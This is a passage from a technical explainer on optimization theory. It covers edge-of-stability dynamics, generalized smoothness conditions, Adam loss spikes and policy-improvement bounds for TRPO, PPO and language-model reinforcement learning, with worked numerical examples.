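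A low curvature reading from such a run could mislead a developer into thinking that 2/L allows a much higher learning rate. Raising the rate would then carry the weights further along the path, into the region where curvature grows. Cohen and colleagues trained their image classifier at a rate of 0.16, only half what its initial sharpness allowed, and it still reached the edge of stability.

The average loss can also hide changes on particular examples. Kwag and colleagues tracked four groups of images in a car-versus-truck task and compared runs that stayed at the edge of stability with runs that left it. Staying there sped up learning on unusual images and on images with deliberately wrong labels, but slowed it on typical and borderline ones. The effect weakened in tasks with more classes. The descent lemma covers only the average loss, so it would allow such a shift even where its premise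 holds, including a shift away from the rare examples that a safety test is meant to check.

To use the lemma across a whole fine-tuning run, a developer would need a bound on the sharpness the run will reach with the chosen learning rate, optimizer and batch size. A measurement at the starting checkpoint gives only the sharpness before those choices have affected it.

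## Why training still makes progress, and weaker smoothness conditions

At the edge of stability, the descent lemma no longer applies, yet a neural network's loss usually keeps falling over hundreds of steps because the curvature changes as the weights move.

### Self-stabilization

A quadratic approximation of the loss treats the curvature as fixed. Damian, Nichani and Lee (2022), in *Self-Stabilization*, add the next term, the cubic one, which describes how curvature varies from place to place. Let u be the sharpest direction, x the weights' displacement along it, and S the sharpness. The gradient at the displaced point is then approximately

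∇L + xSu + ½x²∇S

The first term is the ordinary slope. The second makes the weights swing back and forth, but it roughly cancels over two steps because x changes sign. The third contains x², so it always has the same sign. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so in every update this term adds a small step towards lower sharpness.

Two quantities set the pace. The first, α = −∇L·∇S, measures how strongly lowering the loss raises the sharpness. The second, β = ‖∇S‖², measures how strongly the oscillation can lower it. If y is the amount by which sharpness exceeds 2/η, the updates are approximately

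x⁺ = −(1 + ηy)x

y⁺ = y + η(α − βx²/2)

These two equations produce a cycle with four stages:

1. While x is small, the sharpness rises by about ηα per step.
2. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows.
3. Once the size of x passes √(2α/β), the cubic term wins and the sharpness falls.
4. Once the sharpness is below 2/η, the oscillation shrinks and the cycle can begin again.

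A function from Li, Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Loss Spike in Training Neural Networks*, shows the cycle with only two weights, a and b:

f(a, b) = (50a + 200)b² − a + 5

The curvature along b is 100a + 400. When b is near zero, raising a lowers the loss but also raises this curvature. The slope along a is 50b² − 1, which changes sign at |b| = √(2α/β) ≈ 0.141. With a learning rate of 0.02, the limit on curvature is 100. The following run starts at that limit, with a = −3 and b = 0.05.

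| Step | Size of b | Curvature along b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | 100.0 | 8.13 |
| 5 | 0.070 | 108.6 | 8.18 |
| 9 | 0.150 | 113.0 | 9.15 |
| 13 | 0.334 | 101.1 | 13.63 |
| 16 | 0.185 | 76.1 | 9.54 |
| 18 | 0.047 | 75.7 | 8.33 |

The run doesn't diverge, but it makes no lasting progress either, because on this function that would require raising a, which raises the curvature. A real network has many directions that lower the loss without raising the sharpness, and gradient descent keeps moving along those.

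Damian and colleagues prove this by comparing gradient descent with a constrained path. The constrained path also follows the gradient, but after each step it returns to the set of weights where sharpness is at most 2/η and the loss has no slope along the sharpest direction. The loss on this path falls steadily. The actual loss is approximately the path's loss plus x²/η, where x is the displacement from the path along the sharpest direction, so it spikes when the oscillation is large and falls back toward the path's loss when the oscillation shrinks.

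The theorem still needs higher-order smoothness, in the form of bounds on the third derivative of the loss and on how fast that derivative changes. It also assumes that sharpness would keep rising without the oscillation and that only one eigenvalue has reached the limit. Under these assumptions, the prediction holds for about 1/ε steps, where ε = η√α, which is too few to prove that training converges. In full-batch experiments, the predictions closely matched the training of a small fully connected network and a small convolutional network on images, and of a two-layer transformer on text. Some other runs, especially with logistic loss, violated the third-derivative assumption, and predicting them required a more general set of equations.

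### Central flows

When several eigenvalues reach the limit together, the oscillations interact and can become chaotic. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, therefore stop tracking individual swings and derive an equation for the time-averaged path. With one eigenvalue at the limit, it is

dw/dt = −η[∇L(w) + ½σ²∇S(w)], where σ² = 2⟨∇S, −∇L⟩/‖∇S‖²

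Here σ² is the average squared size of the oscillation. The sharpness stays exactly at 2/η only when σ² equals 2α/β, the square of the threshold in the four-stage cycle. When several eigenvalues are at the limit, a covariance matrix Σ replaces σ². When no eigenvalue is at the limit, the extra term vanishes and the equation describes gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

The loss never rises along the central flow. The flow follows the negative gradient minus the part that would push sharpness past the limit, and what remains points downhill or is zero. The average loss of the actual run is higher than the flow's by about tr(Σ)/η, where tr(Σ) is the total variance of the oscillation.

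Cohen and colleagues ran the flow alongside real full-batch training on six architectures, including a vision transformer, a text-style transformer and Mamba, a sequence model that doesn't use attention. The tasks were small. The image models trained on a subset of CIFAR-10, and the others on a synthetic sorting task. They tested gradient descent and two versions of RMSProp, an optimizer that resembles Adam without momentum. The flow generally stayed close to the real weights, and it predicted the smoothed loss curve and the size of the oscillations.

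The fit was worse at high learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks with ReLU or max pooling. It was also often worse with cross-entropy, the loss that language models use. The derivation is informal and doesn't cover momentum or mini-batches. At very high learning rates, real training sometimes diverged partway through, while the central flow never did, so a steadily falling loss on the flow doesn't guarantee that real training will stay stable.

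### Curvature that grows with the gradient

Other researchers keep the promise of progress at every step and weaken the condition instead. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *Why gradient clipping accelerates training*, noticed that in language-model training the curvature was highest where the gradient was largest. They proposed (L₀, L₁)-smoothness:

‖∇²f(w)‖ ≤ L₀ + L₁‖∇f(w)‖

The left side is the size of the Hessian. This weaker condition covers some functions that are not L-smooth, such as x⁴. The slope of x⁴, 4x³, grows faster than its curvature, 12x². The curvature is never more than 2 + 3 × 4|x|³, so the condition holds everywhere with L₀ = 2 and L₁ = 3.

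The condition suits gradient clipping, which shortens any step whose gradient norm exceeds a threshold. Zhang and colleagues prove a version of the descent lemma for clipped steps. If h, the learning rate after clipping, is at most 1/(5L₀ + 4L₁‖∇f‖), the step lowers the loss by at least h‖∇f‖²/2. The proof needs the cap on step length because the condition allows the gradient, and with it the curvature, to grow exponentially with distance. Without clipping, a fixed learning rate has to be small enough for the steepest point training might reach, which can make training arbitrarily slower.

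Measurements support the condition in some settings. When Zhang and colleagues trained an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, on a standard text dataset with the usual clipping, curvature and gradient size rose together. They found no such correlation in ordinary training of an image classifier, ResNet-20, but it appeared when they added clipping and raised the learning rate. Their explanation is that without clipping, training is stable only at low learning rates, where it stays in a region of nearly constant curvature. *Parameter-free Clipped Gradient Descent Meets Polyak* (2024) cites measurements in which L₀ was thousands of times smaller than the global constant L, so the permitted steps can be much longer.

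But even for a very simple network, no pair of constants can hold at every setting of the weights. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so the condition requires every minimum to have curvature of at most L₀. The earlier two-weight loss (vw − 1)² violates this because it has arbitrarily sharp minima. As with L-smoothness, a proof has to show that training stays in a region where the condition holds.

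### Layer-wise versions tested on language models

Layers of a transformer differ greatly in scale, and optimizers such as Muon update each weight matrix separately. Riabinin, Shulgin and colleagues (2025), in *Gluon*, therefore give each layer i its own two constants:

‖∇ᵢf(X) − ∇ᵢf(Y)‖ ≤ (Lᵢ⁰ + Lᵢ¹‖∇ᵢf(X)‖) ‖Xᵢ − Yᵢ‖

X and Y are two settings of all the weights, and ∇ᵢf is the part of the gradient for layer i. The condition is also non-Euclidean, meaning that it can measure size by something other than ordinary length. For example, Muon's norm for a change to a hidden layer is the largest factor by which the change, as a matrix, can stretch a vector. A matching "dual" norm measures the gradient.

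The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of NanoGPT on web text for 5,000 steps with unScion, an optimizer closely related to Muon. After each step they divided the change in each layer's gradient by the change in its weights, then fitted the two constants to the results. The fitted formula tracked the measurements closely, with Lᵢ⁰ near zero in every layer. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) reports in its overview of this work that a single constant does much worse.

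The theory also gives a suggested step size of about 1/Lᵢ¹. This was 0.014 for the transformer blocks and 0.77 for the embeddings, compared with 0.018 and 1.08 from earlier manual tuning. Riabinin and colleagues present this match as strong support for the condition, but part of it follows from how they measured smoothness. Each unScion step has a fixed length t in the layer's norm, so the measured smoothness is the change in the gradient divided by t. If two successive gradients have similar norms, the change can be at most about twice that norm, whatever the loss function. The fitted Lᵢ¹ then can't be much above 2/t, so the suggested step can't be much below half the step the run already used.

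The fitted values, about 70 and 1.3, correspond to gradients that changed by 1.3 to 1.4 times their own norm at each step. Successive gradients came from different batches, so some of that change is sampling noise. Riabinin and colleagues also trained a small image network with full-batch gradients, which removes the noise. The formula still fitted, but the cap of roughly 2/t applies there too.

Taken literally, the condition is also false for any network whose layers interact. If only layer 2 changes, the right-hand side for layer 1 is zero, so layer 1's gradient would have to stay the same. The proofs avoid this problem by using the condition only between successive points of a training run, where every layer normally changes.

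Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mirror Descent Under Generalized Smoothness*, allow any norm and replace the straight-line relation with any non-decreasing function ℓ:

‖∇²f(x)h‖\* ≤ ℓ(‖∇f(x)‖\*) ‖h‖

Here h is a direction and the star marks the dual norm. The choice of norm can determine whether the bound grows with the number of weights, n. For the function (x₁ + … + xₙ)⁴/4, measuring steps by ordinary length gives ℓ(g) = n + 2√n·g, while measuring them by the sum of their absolute changes gives 1 + 2g. Yu and colleagues fitted the layer-wise formula to GPT-2 models and small image networks and again found close agreement. In a six-layer translation transformer, curvature rose with the gradient as the condition requires. But most of their convergence proofs apply to convex functions, which curve upwards everywhere, and a neural network's loss isn't convex.

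### Smoothness along the step

For directional smoothness, the number M that replaces L for a single step from x to y, Mishkin and colleagues give three formulas.

- The point-wise version is 2‖∇f(y) − ∇f(x)‖/‖y − x‖. It needs only the gradients at the two ends, but the guarantee holds only for convex functions.
- The path-wise version is the largest value, over fractions t of the way along, of ⟨∇f(x + t(y − x)) − ∇f(x), y − x⟩/(t‖y − x‖²). It works for any differentiable function but requires knowledge of the whole segment.
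- The optimal version is |f(y) − f(x) − ⟨∇f(x), y − x⟩| divided by ½‖y − x‖². It is the smallest number that works, and it needs the loss at the new point.

The optimal version is the easiest to calculate for a network, but a developer who already knows the loss at the new point can just check whether it fell.

The approach is more useful for adding up progress over a whole run. For convex functions, Mishkin and colleagues separate the steps with η below 2/M, which reduce the gap to the best loss, from the other steps, which may increase it. Their bound allows some increases as long as the reductions outweigh them. On logistic regression, it was tighter than the standard bound based on L, but they didn't test it on neural networks.

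Galli, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *Flatland*, use smoothness along a segment to analyse a method that works on networks. It tries a step, halves or doubles the learning rate as needed, and accepts the step only if

f(w⁺) ≤ R − cη‖∇f(w)‖²

where c is a small positive number and R is a reference value at least as high as the current loss. In their main version, R is a weighted average of earlier losses. A step may therefore raise the loss, but never above R, and so never above the loss at the start of training. This guarantee comes from checking each step, so it needs no advance knowledge of L.

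They also prove, without assuming global L-smoothness, that the gradient shrinks to zero. However, the proof requires the set of weights with loss no higher than at the start to be closed and bounded. The two-weight loss (vw − 1)² violates this because its minima extend to infinity. Adding a penalty on large weights would fix that.

In full-batch experiments on small sets of images, the method often kept the product of learning rate and sharpness above 2 from the start, and many runs trained well. Others quickly entered extremely flat regions and stayed there for many iterations without reducing the training loss much. These runs still nearly met the theorem's criterion, because the gradient in those regions was close to zero. Capping the learning rate made these runs succeed.

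### The objection from ReLU

All the conditions so far assume that the loss has a gradient everywhere, which isn't true of ReLU networks. Kumar (2024), in *GD doesn't make the cut*, argues that results for smooth losses are therefore a poor guide to these networks. A training step can cross a kink without landing on it, as the step on |x| from 0.1 to −0.2 did earlier, so the common reply that training almost never lands exactly on a kink doesn't settle the matter.

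Kumar adds that the minima of ReLU networks often lie at kinks, where gradient-based methods have trouble settling. For a convex function, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of 1/ε steps if the function is L-smooth, but 1/ε² if it is only Lipschitz. In Kumar's experiments on image classifiers, networks with the smooth activation GELU trained faster than ReLU networks, especially at greater depth. The difference disappeared with batch normalization, which rescales the values inside the network. A smooth but very sharply bent activation trained more slowly than ReLU, so differentiability can't be the whole explanation.

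One reply is that the problem matters less for language models, and Kumar agrees that transformers mostly use differentiable activations such as GELU. Yu and colleagues take another approach and exempt a set of points with zero volume from their smoothness condition. The function can lack a second derivative at those points, but it must still have a first derivative everywhere, so the condition doesn't cover ReLU's kinks.

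Smooth theory can approximate how a ReLU network trains, even though proofs that assume L-smoothness don't cover such networks. In a small ReLU image classifier, Li and colleagues saw the loss rise when sharpness exceeded 2/η and decrease when sharpness fell below that threshold, as the theory predicts. But the theory is less accurate for ReLU networks than for smooth ones. When Cohen and colleagues gradually changed a network's activation from GELU to ReLU, the central flow matched the actual training run less closely.

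### Catapults and loss spikes

Self-stabilization takes time, and the loss can rise a lot before it takes effect. If training starts with sharpness above 2/η, the loss may shoot up while the weights jump to a flatter region, after which training proceeds normally. Researchers call this a catapult. Cohen and colleagues liken the edge of stability, when there is one unstable direction, to a series of catapults.

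Damian and colleagues suggest that learning-rate warmup helps because each small increase in the rate triggers a small reduction in sharpness. If the rate starts far too high, the weights may diverge before the sharpness can fall.

Loss spikes later in training can come from the same process. In the two-weight example, the loss climbed from 8.1 to 13.6 and came back down within 18 steps. Li and colleagues attribute such spikes under plain gradient descent to regions where sharpness increases as the loss decreases.

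Adam can produce loss spikes even when the curvature never changes. In *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam*, Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran Adam on the function ½θ², whose curvature is 1 everywhere. Plain gradient descent converges here at any learning rate below 2, but with Adam, at rates far below 2, the loss fell steadily and then spiked.

Adam's running average of squared gradients, v, caused the spike. Each new gradient g updates it to v⁺ = β₂v + (1 − β₂)g². Gradients shrink near the minimum, so v shrinks and the effective learning rate η/√v grows. The spike came when this rate reached about 38, the stability limit for the usual momentum setting. Lowering η didn't prevent it, because √v fell further before the spike began.

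Larger gradients should then raise v and shorten the steps, but v reacts slowly. With the default β₂ of 0.999, a gradient ten times as large as √v raises √v by only about 5%. With β₂ = 0.9, the same gradient would more than triple √v. Bai and colleagues found that brief violations of the limit cause ordinary oscillations, while sustained violations cause spikes. They saw the same mechanism in small networks and in transformers, and lowering β₂ reduced the spikes.

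Curvature along the gradient predicted the start of a spike better than the largest eigenvalue did, because a large eigenvalue causes no visible harm until the updates have a substantial component along its eigenvector.

The quadratic example is the most troubling result for a safe-update guarantee. Its loss satisfies the strongest smoothness condition with the best possible constant, yet Adam still does not lower the loss at every step.

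### Average progress and constants from the same run

The self-stabilization and central-flow analyses describe progress on average rather than at every step, but a developer deploys one particular set of weights. Someone who stopped the two-weight run at step 13 would get a loss of 13.6, although the loss was close to 8 for much of the cycle. Predictions can also fluctuate. In a plot by Cohen and colleagues, a network's prediction on one example fluctuates erratically under gradient descent but changes steadily along the central flow. A safety test on one checkpoint could therefore give a different result from the same test a few steps later.

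Averaging the weights over recent steps, or lowering the learning rate at the end of training, brings the model closer to the central path. Either one produces a new model, so the developer should run the safety tests on that model and not on the checkpoints it came from.

The weaker smoothness conditions still give a guarantee for each step, but it depends on constants that nobody knows in advance. The values that Riabinin and colleagues fitted describe the 5,000 steps they measured, and the fit doesn't guarantee that they hold at later steps or in another run. Fitting the constants on one run and testing them on another would be stronger evidence. Riabinin and colleagues come closest to this with AdamW, where they found a similar difference in smoothness between the embeddings and the transformer blocks. They suggest using such measurements to choose learning rates for a different optimizer,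 which helps with tuning but doesn't provide a bound.

Alternatively, an optimizer can learn the constants during training. *Adaptive Normalized Gradient Method for (L₀, L₁)-smooth Problems* (2026) presents a method that keeps a set of possible pairs (L₀, L₁) and narrows it when a trial step fails. The paper proves that the method never discards a valid pair, provided one exists to begin with. This works for training loss because the optimizer can measure a failed step and undo it. To use the same approach for safety, a developer would need a test that reliably detects an unsafe update before anyone uses the model.

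## Proofs that each policy update improves reward

The descent lemma covers a loss measured on fixed data. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from rewards for its own actions, so an update also changes the data. The new policy can reach situations that the old one never reached. The best-known proof of improvement for this setting measures an update by how much it changes the policy's action probabilities, and does not require smoothness in the weights.

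### Policy, return and advantage

At each step, an agent in state s picks an action a with probability π(a|s), where π is its policy. The environment then gives a reward and moves to a new state. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37, and the weights on all steps add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 100. J(π) is the expected return of policy π.

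The value V(s) is the expected return from state s under π. The advantage A(s, a) is the change in that expected return if the agent takes action a and follows π afterwards. In every state, the average advantage over actions drawn from π is zero.

### The policy-improvement bound

Kakade and Langford proved the first bound of this kind in 2002, but only for new policies that mix the old policy with another one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) extended the bound to any two policies.

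Their proof starts from an exact identity. For an old policy π and a new policy π′, J(π′) − J(π) equals the expected discounted sum of the old policy's advantages along a run of π′. An advantage is the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the current state. In the sum, the values of all states after the first cancel, leaving the expected return of π′ minus the expected value of the starting state under π.

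A developer can't use this identity directly, because it needs states from runs of π′. The proof therefore defines a predicted gain G, which takes actions from π′ but states from runs of π. G has the correct value and slope when the two policies are equal. The proof must still bound G's error when they differ.

Let d be the largest total variation distance between the policies in any state, and M the largest absolute advantage. If both policies draw their actions from a shared random seed, they can be made to disagree with probability at most d in each state. A disagreement changes the advantage by at most 2M, so the average advantage of π′ in any state is at most 2dM in size. The two runs stay in the same state until their first disagreement, which happens within t steps with probability at most 1 − (1 − d)ᵗ. The error in G at step t is therefore at most 4dM[1 − (1 − d)ᵗ]. Adding this up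 over all steps with the discount weights gives

error ≤ 4γMd² / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ + γd)] ≤ 4γMd² / (1 − γ)²

and so

J(π′) ≥ J(π) + G − 4γMd² / (1 − γ)²

The penalty contains d² because an error in G requires the new policy to disagree with the old one twice, once to reach an unfamiliar state and once to act differently there. Suppose an agent that frees disk space can delete a file and then its backup. Deleting only one gives a reward of 1, and deleting both gives −100. The old policy deletes neither, and the new one deletes each with independent probability 0.05. The predicted gain is 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.1. The true change is 0.095 − 0.25 = −0.155, because the agent deletes both in an average of one run in 400.

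In this example, M is 101, the reward lost by deleting the backup when the file is already gone. The old policy never enters that state, so its data contain no information about M. The theorem requires M to cover every state and action, and d to cover every state. It also assumes exact advantages, but real training uses estimates.

The theorem does not involve weights, so it applies to a lookup table, a ReLU network, or a mixture-of-experts model whose routing changes discontinuously, provided the change leaves the action probabilities close to the old ones.

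### How small an update must be

The average advantage of π′ is at most 2dM in any state, so the predicted gain G is at most 2dM/(1 − γ). The theorem can guarantee improvement only if this upper bound exceeds the penalty. The table compares the two for γ = 0.99, in multiples of M. The sharper penalty is the first of the two error bounds above, and the stated penalty is the second.

| Largest total variation distance d | Highest possible predicted gain | Sharper penalty | Stated penalty |
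|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.20 | 0.036 | 0.040 |
| 0.005 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.99 |
| 0.0101 | 2.02 | 2.02 | 4.04 |
| 0.02 | 4.00 | 5.3 | 15.8 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 36 | 396 |

With the sharper penalty, the gain can exceed the penalty only if d is below (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.0101. With the stated penalty, the limit is half that, about 0.005. The theorem therefore can't guarantee improvement from an update that changes more than about one action in a hundred in even one state, however large its predicted gain, though such an update may still improve the policy.

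The limit shrinks as the discount approaches 1. It is 0.11 at γ = 0.9, 0.001 at γ = 0.999 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.9999. At γ = 1 the penalty is infinite for any change. Some of this reflects a real difficulty, because errors compound over long tasks. If any mistake is fatal, an agent that errs on 1% of steps survives a 100-step task 37% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 0.004% of the time.

### TRPO and PPO

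Schulman and colleagues note that the penalty in their theorem would make steps very small. Their practical algorithm, TRPO, replaces the penalty with a trust region, a fixed limit on the KL divergence between the old and new policies. The limit applies to the average divergence over visited states, since computing the maximum over all states is impractical.

TRPO relies on smoothness in the weights when it chooses a step that meets this limit. For a small weight change Δw, the average KL divergence is approximately ½ΔwᵀFΔw, where F is the Fisher information matrix. TRPO approximates G as linear in the weights with gradient g, moves along s = F⁻¹g, and sets the step length to √(2δ/sᵀFs), where δ is the limit. These approximations are accurate only if the action probabilities vary smoothly over the whole step.

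TRPO then checks the result by computing the actual divergence and predicted gain on the sampled states, and shortens the step until the divergence is within the limit and the gain is positive. Schulman and colleagues report that without this check the algorithm occasionally takes steps that cause a catastrophic loss of performance. The check works for any policy, smooth or not, but it doesn't cover states missing from the sample.

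The experiments limited the average KL divergence to 0.01 and used a discount of 0.99. The simulated robots drew actions from a Gaussian distribution. If an update shifts only the mean of that distribution and uses the full limit, the total variation distance between the old and new policies is at least 0.056 in at least one state. That is over five times the largest distance at which the theorem could guarantee improvement.

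The algorithm nevertheless learned to control a simulated swimmer, hopper and walker, while an earlier method with a fixed penalty never got the hopper or walker to move forward. On a pole-balancing task small enough to enforce a limit on the maximum divergence, doing so only slowed learning somewhat. These results are evidence that the worst case in the proof is rare on such tasks, though they don't rule it out. The policies were also small, with at most 8,206 parameters for the simulated robots and 33,500 for Atari games.

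*Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) derives an improvement bound that penalizes the average divergence instead of the maximum. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) proves a limit on how much reward a TRPO-style update can lose. This is weaker than a guarantee of improvement, but it applies to the kind of step that TRPO takes.

Most language-model training uses a simpler successor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), or a variant such as GRPO, which scores each response against others to the same prompt. PPO computes the ratio r = π′(a|s)/π(a|s) for each sampled action. With the common setting of 0.2, PPO stops rewarding increases in r above 1.2 for actions with a positive advantage, and decreases below 0.8 for actions with a negative advantage.

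This clipping removes the incentive to push a ratio further out of range, but the ratio can still move further out because updates for other actions change the same weights. Even if the ratio for every action stayed between 0.8 and 1.2, the total variation distance could be 0.1, ten times the certifiable distance at γ = 0.99.

The ratio is also a poor measure of distance when there are many possible actions. The total variation distance is half the average of |r − 1| over the old policy's actions, but PPO clips the ratio for each sampled action separately. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples. Raising a token's probability from 0.0001 to 0.01 gives a ratio of 100, far outside the clipping range, but moves only about 0.01 of the total probability. Lowering another token's probability from 0.99 to 0.80 gives a ratio of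 0.81, which PPO allows, but moves 0.19.

### Step sizes from smoothing policies

Another family of proofs does rely on smoothness in the weights. These proofs derive a learning rate at which plain gradient ascent on the expected return J never lowers it. Pirotta and colleagues did this in 2013 for Gaussian policies, and *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (Papini, Pirotta and Restelli, 2019) generalized the result. The 2019 paper treats safety as part of the reward, so a policy that never loses reward never becomes less safe, but the guarantee doesn't cover hazards that the reward doesn't measure.

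They call a class of policies smoothing if it is twice differentiable in the weights w, the set of allowed weights is convex, and three constants exist such that, in every state and for all allowed weights,

- the average of ‖∇log π(a|s)‖ is at most ψ
- the average of ‖∇log π(a|s)‖² is at most κ
- the average of ‖∇²log π(a|s)‖ is at most ξ

The averages are over the policy's own actions, and the derivatives are with respect to the weights. If R is the largest absolute reward in one step, J is then L-smooth with

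L = R/(1 − γ)² × [2γψ²/(1 − γ) + κ + ξ]

The rest is the descent lemma turned upside down. A learning rate of 1/L raises the expected return by at least ‖∇J‖²/(2L).

Unlike most constants in this subject, this L can be calculated from a formula before training. Papini and colleagues do this for softmax policies, which give each action a probability proportional to e^(w·φ/τ), where φ is a list of features and τ is a temperature. If rewards and features are bounded by 1, the temperature is 1 and the discount γ is 0.99, L is about 8 million. For a gradient of length 1, the safe step then has length 0.000000125 and the guaranteed improvement is about 0.00000006, on a scale where returns run from −100 to 100. When γ is near 1, making the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) ten times longer makes L about a thousand times larger.

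Those figures assume an exact gradient. With a gradient estimated from sampled episodes, the guarantee holds only with a chosen probability, and the number of episodes must grow as the gradient shrinks. Under their batch-size rule and their variance bound for a basic estimator, a single update at a gradient length of 1 needs about 1.6 billion episodes of 500 steps for 95% confidence. Better estimators have lower variance, but this is far more episodes than people use for an update in practice.

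The conditions also don't carry over to deep networks. In the Gaussian and softmax examples, the weights multiply fixed features, so the derivatives of log π stay bounded however large the weights get. In a deep network, the weights of different layers multiply each other, so the derivatives can grow with the weights. A proof would have to assume the weights stay in a bounded region, as with the loss.

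### Fractal and noisy reward landscapes

Randomness in the policy makes J smooth in these proofs. For Gaussian policies, L is proportional to 1/σ², where σ is the standard deviation of the actions, so halving σ makes L four times larger. A deterministic policy has no randomness, and its return can be extremely rough.

*Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (2023) analyses the roughness in chaotic control tasks. In a chaotic system, a small gap between two trajectories grows like e^(λt), where the Lyapunov exponent λ is the rate of separation. The discount shrinks the weight of step t like γᵗ. If γe^λ is below 1, discounting wins and the effect of a small weight change stays proportionate. If it is above 1, the theorem guarantees only that

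|J(w) − J(w′)| ≤ C‖w − w′‖^p, with p = −log γ / λ

Mathematicians call this Hölder continuity. At p = 1 it is the Lipschitz condition, and smaller values of p allow rougher functions. If nearby trajectories double their separation at every step and γ is 0.99, then p is 0.0145, and shrinking a weight change by a factor of a million lowers the upper bound on the change in return by only 18%. J is continuous, but this bound can't guarantee a small change in return at any practical step size.

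The inequality gives only an upper bound on the roughness of the return, so the return may be smoother than the bound allows. The paper argues that the landscape becomes fractal, with roughness at every scale, when the discount factor is close to 1 and the reward differs between the diverging trajectories.

None of this contradicts the policy-improvement bound. If two deterministic policies choose even slightly different actions, the total variation distance between them is 1, so the bound does not guarantee improvement. Adding noise makes the distributions overlap and reduces the distance.

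Noise also smooths the landscape. *Understanding the impact of entropy on policy optimization* (2018) observed this effect in high-dimensional tasks. *Mollification Effects of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) attributes it to averaging the return over nearby actions, which is why gradients can point uphill even when the original landscape is fractal. But when the region around the best policy is very narrow, the noise can smooth that region away. And if a developer trains with noise and then switches it off for deployment, the smoothed landscape doesn't describe the deployed policy.

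Besides chaos, roughness can come from ending an episode early, as many simulations do when a robot falls. *Accelerated Policy Learning with Parallel Differentiable Simulation* (2022) points out that this adds discontinuities to the optimization problem. Rahn, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) report in *Policy Optimization in a Noisy Neighborhood* that a single update in continuous control can lead to a wide range of returns.

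Other landscapes look benign. *Visualizing Movement Control Optimization Landscapes* (2019) plotted the return around trained policies for four simulated bodies, including a humanoid, and found almost spherical peaks. Each plot covered a two-dimensional slice of weight space with a 100-by-100 grid, using the mean of ten episodes at each point. The plots would not show fine structure between grid points or in other directions. They are good evidence that broad hills exist around trained policies, but they can't establish a Lipschitz constant.

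### Language models, long responses and no discount

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, and the action is the next token. The reward often comes only at the end, for example for a correct answer. Developers usually set the discount to 1 because an early token matters no more than a late one. This makes the classical penalty infinite.

*Fibration Policy Optimization* (Li, Tsu and colleagues, 2026) states as a theorem that the trust region derived from the classical bound contains only the old policy at γ = 1, because its radius is (1 − γ)/(8γ). This happens partly because the formula allows for endless episodes. Real responses have a maximum length T, and a finite T gives a finite penalty.

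Qi and colleagues derive such a bound:

J(π′) − J(π) ≥ G − 2RT(T − 1)d²

Here R is the largest absolute reward for a response and d is again the largest total variation distance for any next token. G can't exceed 2RTd, so the bound can certify an improvement only if d is below 1/(T − 1). This limit is 0.0101 for 100 tokens, the same as at a discount of 0.99, and 0.00024 for 4,096 tokens.

They also give a bound whose penalty is 4RD, where D is the expected sum of the total variation distances over a response. This penalty doesn't depend on the square of the response length or on a maximum over states, and they consider the bound better suited to practical training. But the predicted gain G is at most 2RD, so the penalty is always at least twice the gain. The bound can therefore limit how much an update harms the policy, but it can never prove that an update helps.

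Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the dependence on length. KL divergence adds up over tokens, and Pinsker's inequality takes the square root of the total, so the shift in the contexts a model reaches grows like √t instead of t. That gives an error bound proportional to T^1.5. Another version uses the divergence between whole responses and grows only in proportion to T. They compare the bounds for 4,096 tokens, rewards between 0 and 1, and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 for any token:

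| Bound on the error in G | Growth with length T | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | T² | 1,677 |
| Square root of accumulated KL | T^1.5 | 35.0 |
| Whole-response divergence, from KL | T | 8.2 |
| Whole-response divergence, from total variation | T | 4.1 |

The bounds in the last two rows also assume that whole responses differ little, with a KL divergence of 0.01 or a total variation distance of 0.05. The paper describes its guarantee as the first non-vacuous one for long responses. The 400-fold improvement is substantial, but 4.1 is still more than four times the entire reward scale. The T^1.5 bound falls below 1 only if the largest per-token divergence is below about 0.000003, which is about 35 times smaller than in the example.

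For the same example, the total variation distance between whole responses gives a more useful bound: expected reward can change by at most 0.05. A developer can therefore be sure that the update lowers expected reward only slightly, if at all, but none of the bounds in the table can prove that the update raises it.

### When the sampling and training copies differ

The proofs assume that the responses came from exactly the old policy, but large training systems usually generate text with one program and compute gradients with another. Li and colleagues trace the resulting differences in probabilities to rounding, changes in which experts process a token and, in asynchronous systems, the use of older weights for sampling. The divergence d is then above zero before the update begins.

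Qi and colleagues compared the sampling and training programs on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, a mixture-of-experts model, with identical weights. The probability ratio varied wildly for rare tokens, while the total variation distance was more stable. PPO's clipping can therefore react to numerical noise or fail to catch it. For example, if the sampling copy gave a token a probability of 0.001 and the training copy gives it 0.9, the ratio is 900. If the response earned a negative advantage, PPO leaves that ratio unclipped, and the numerical discrepancy produces a huge gradient.

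*Trust Region Masking* explains why ignoring tokens with extreme ratios doesn't restore the guarantee. The guarantee depends on the divergence between the two policies, and removing a token from the loss doesn't change either policy.

The paper's remedy keeps unreliable responses out of the gradient by dropping any response in which a token's KL divergence exceeds a threshold. It computes the divergence from full distributions instead of single-token ratios. But dropping a response doesn't stop the model from producing a similar one, and the bound requires a limit on the divergence in every context the policies could reach, including those outside the batch. Masking could support a guarantee of improvement only if there were also a proof covering the unsampled contexts and the divergence were far smaller than in the 4,096-token example.

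### Repairs that keep the form of a trust region

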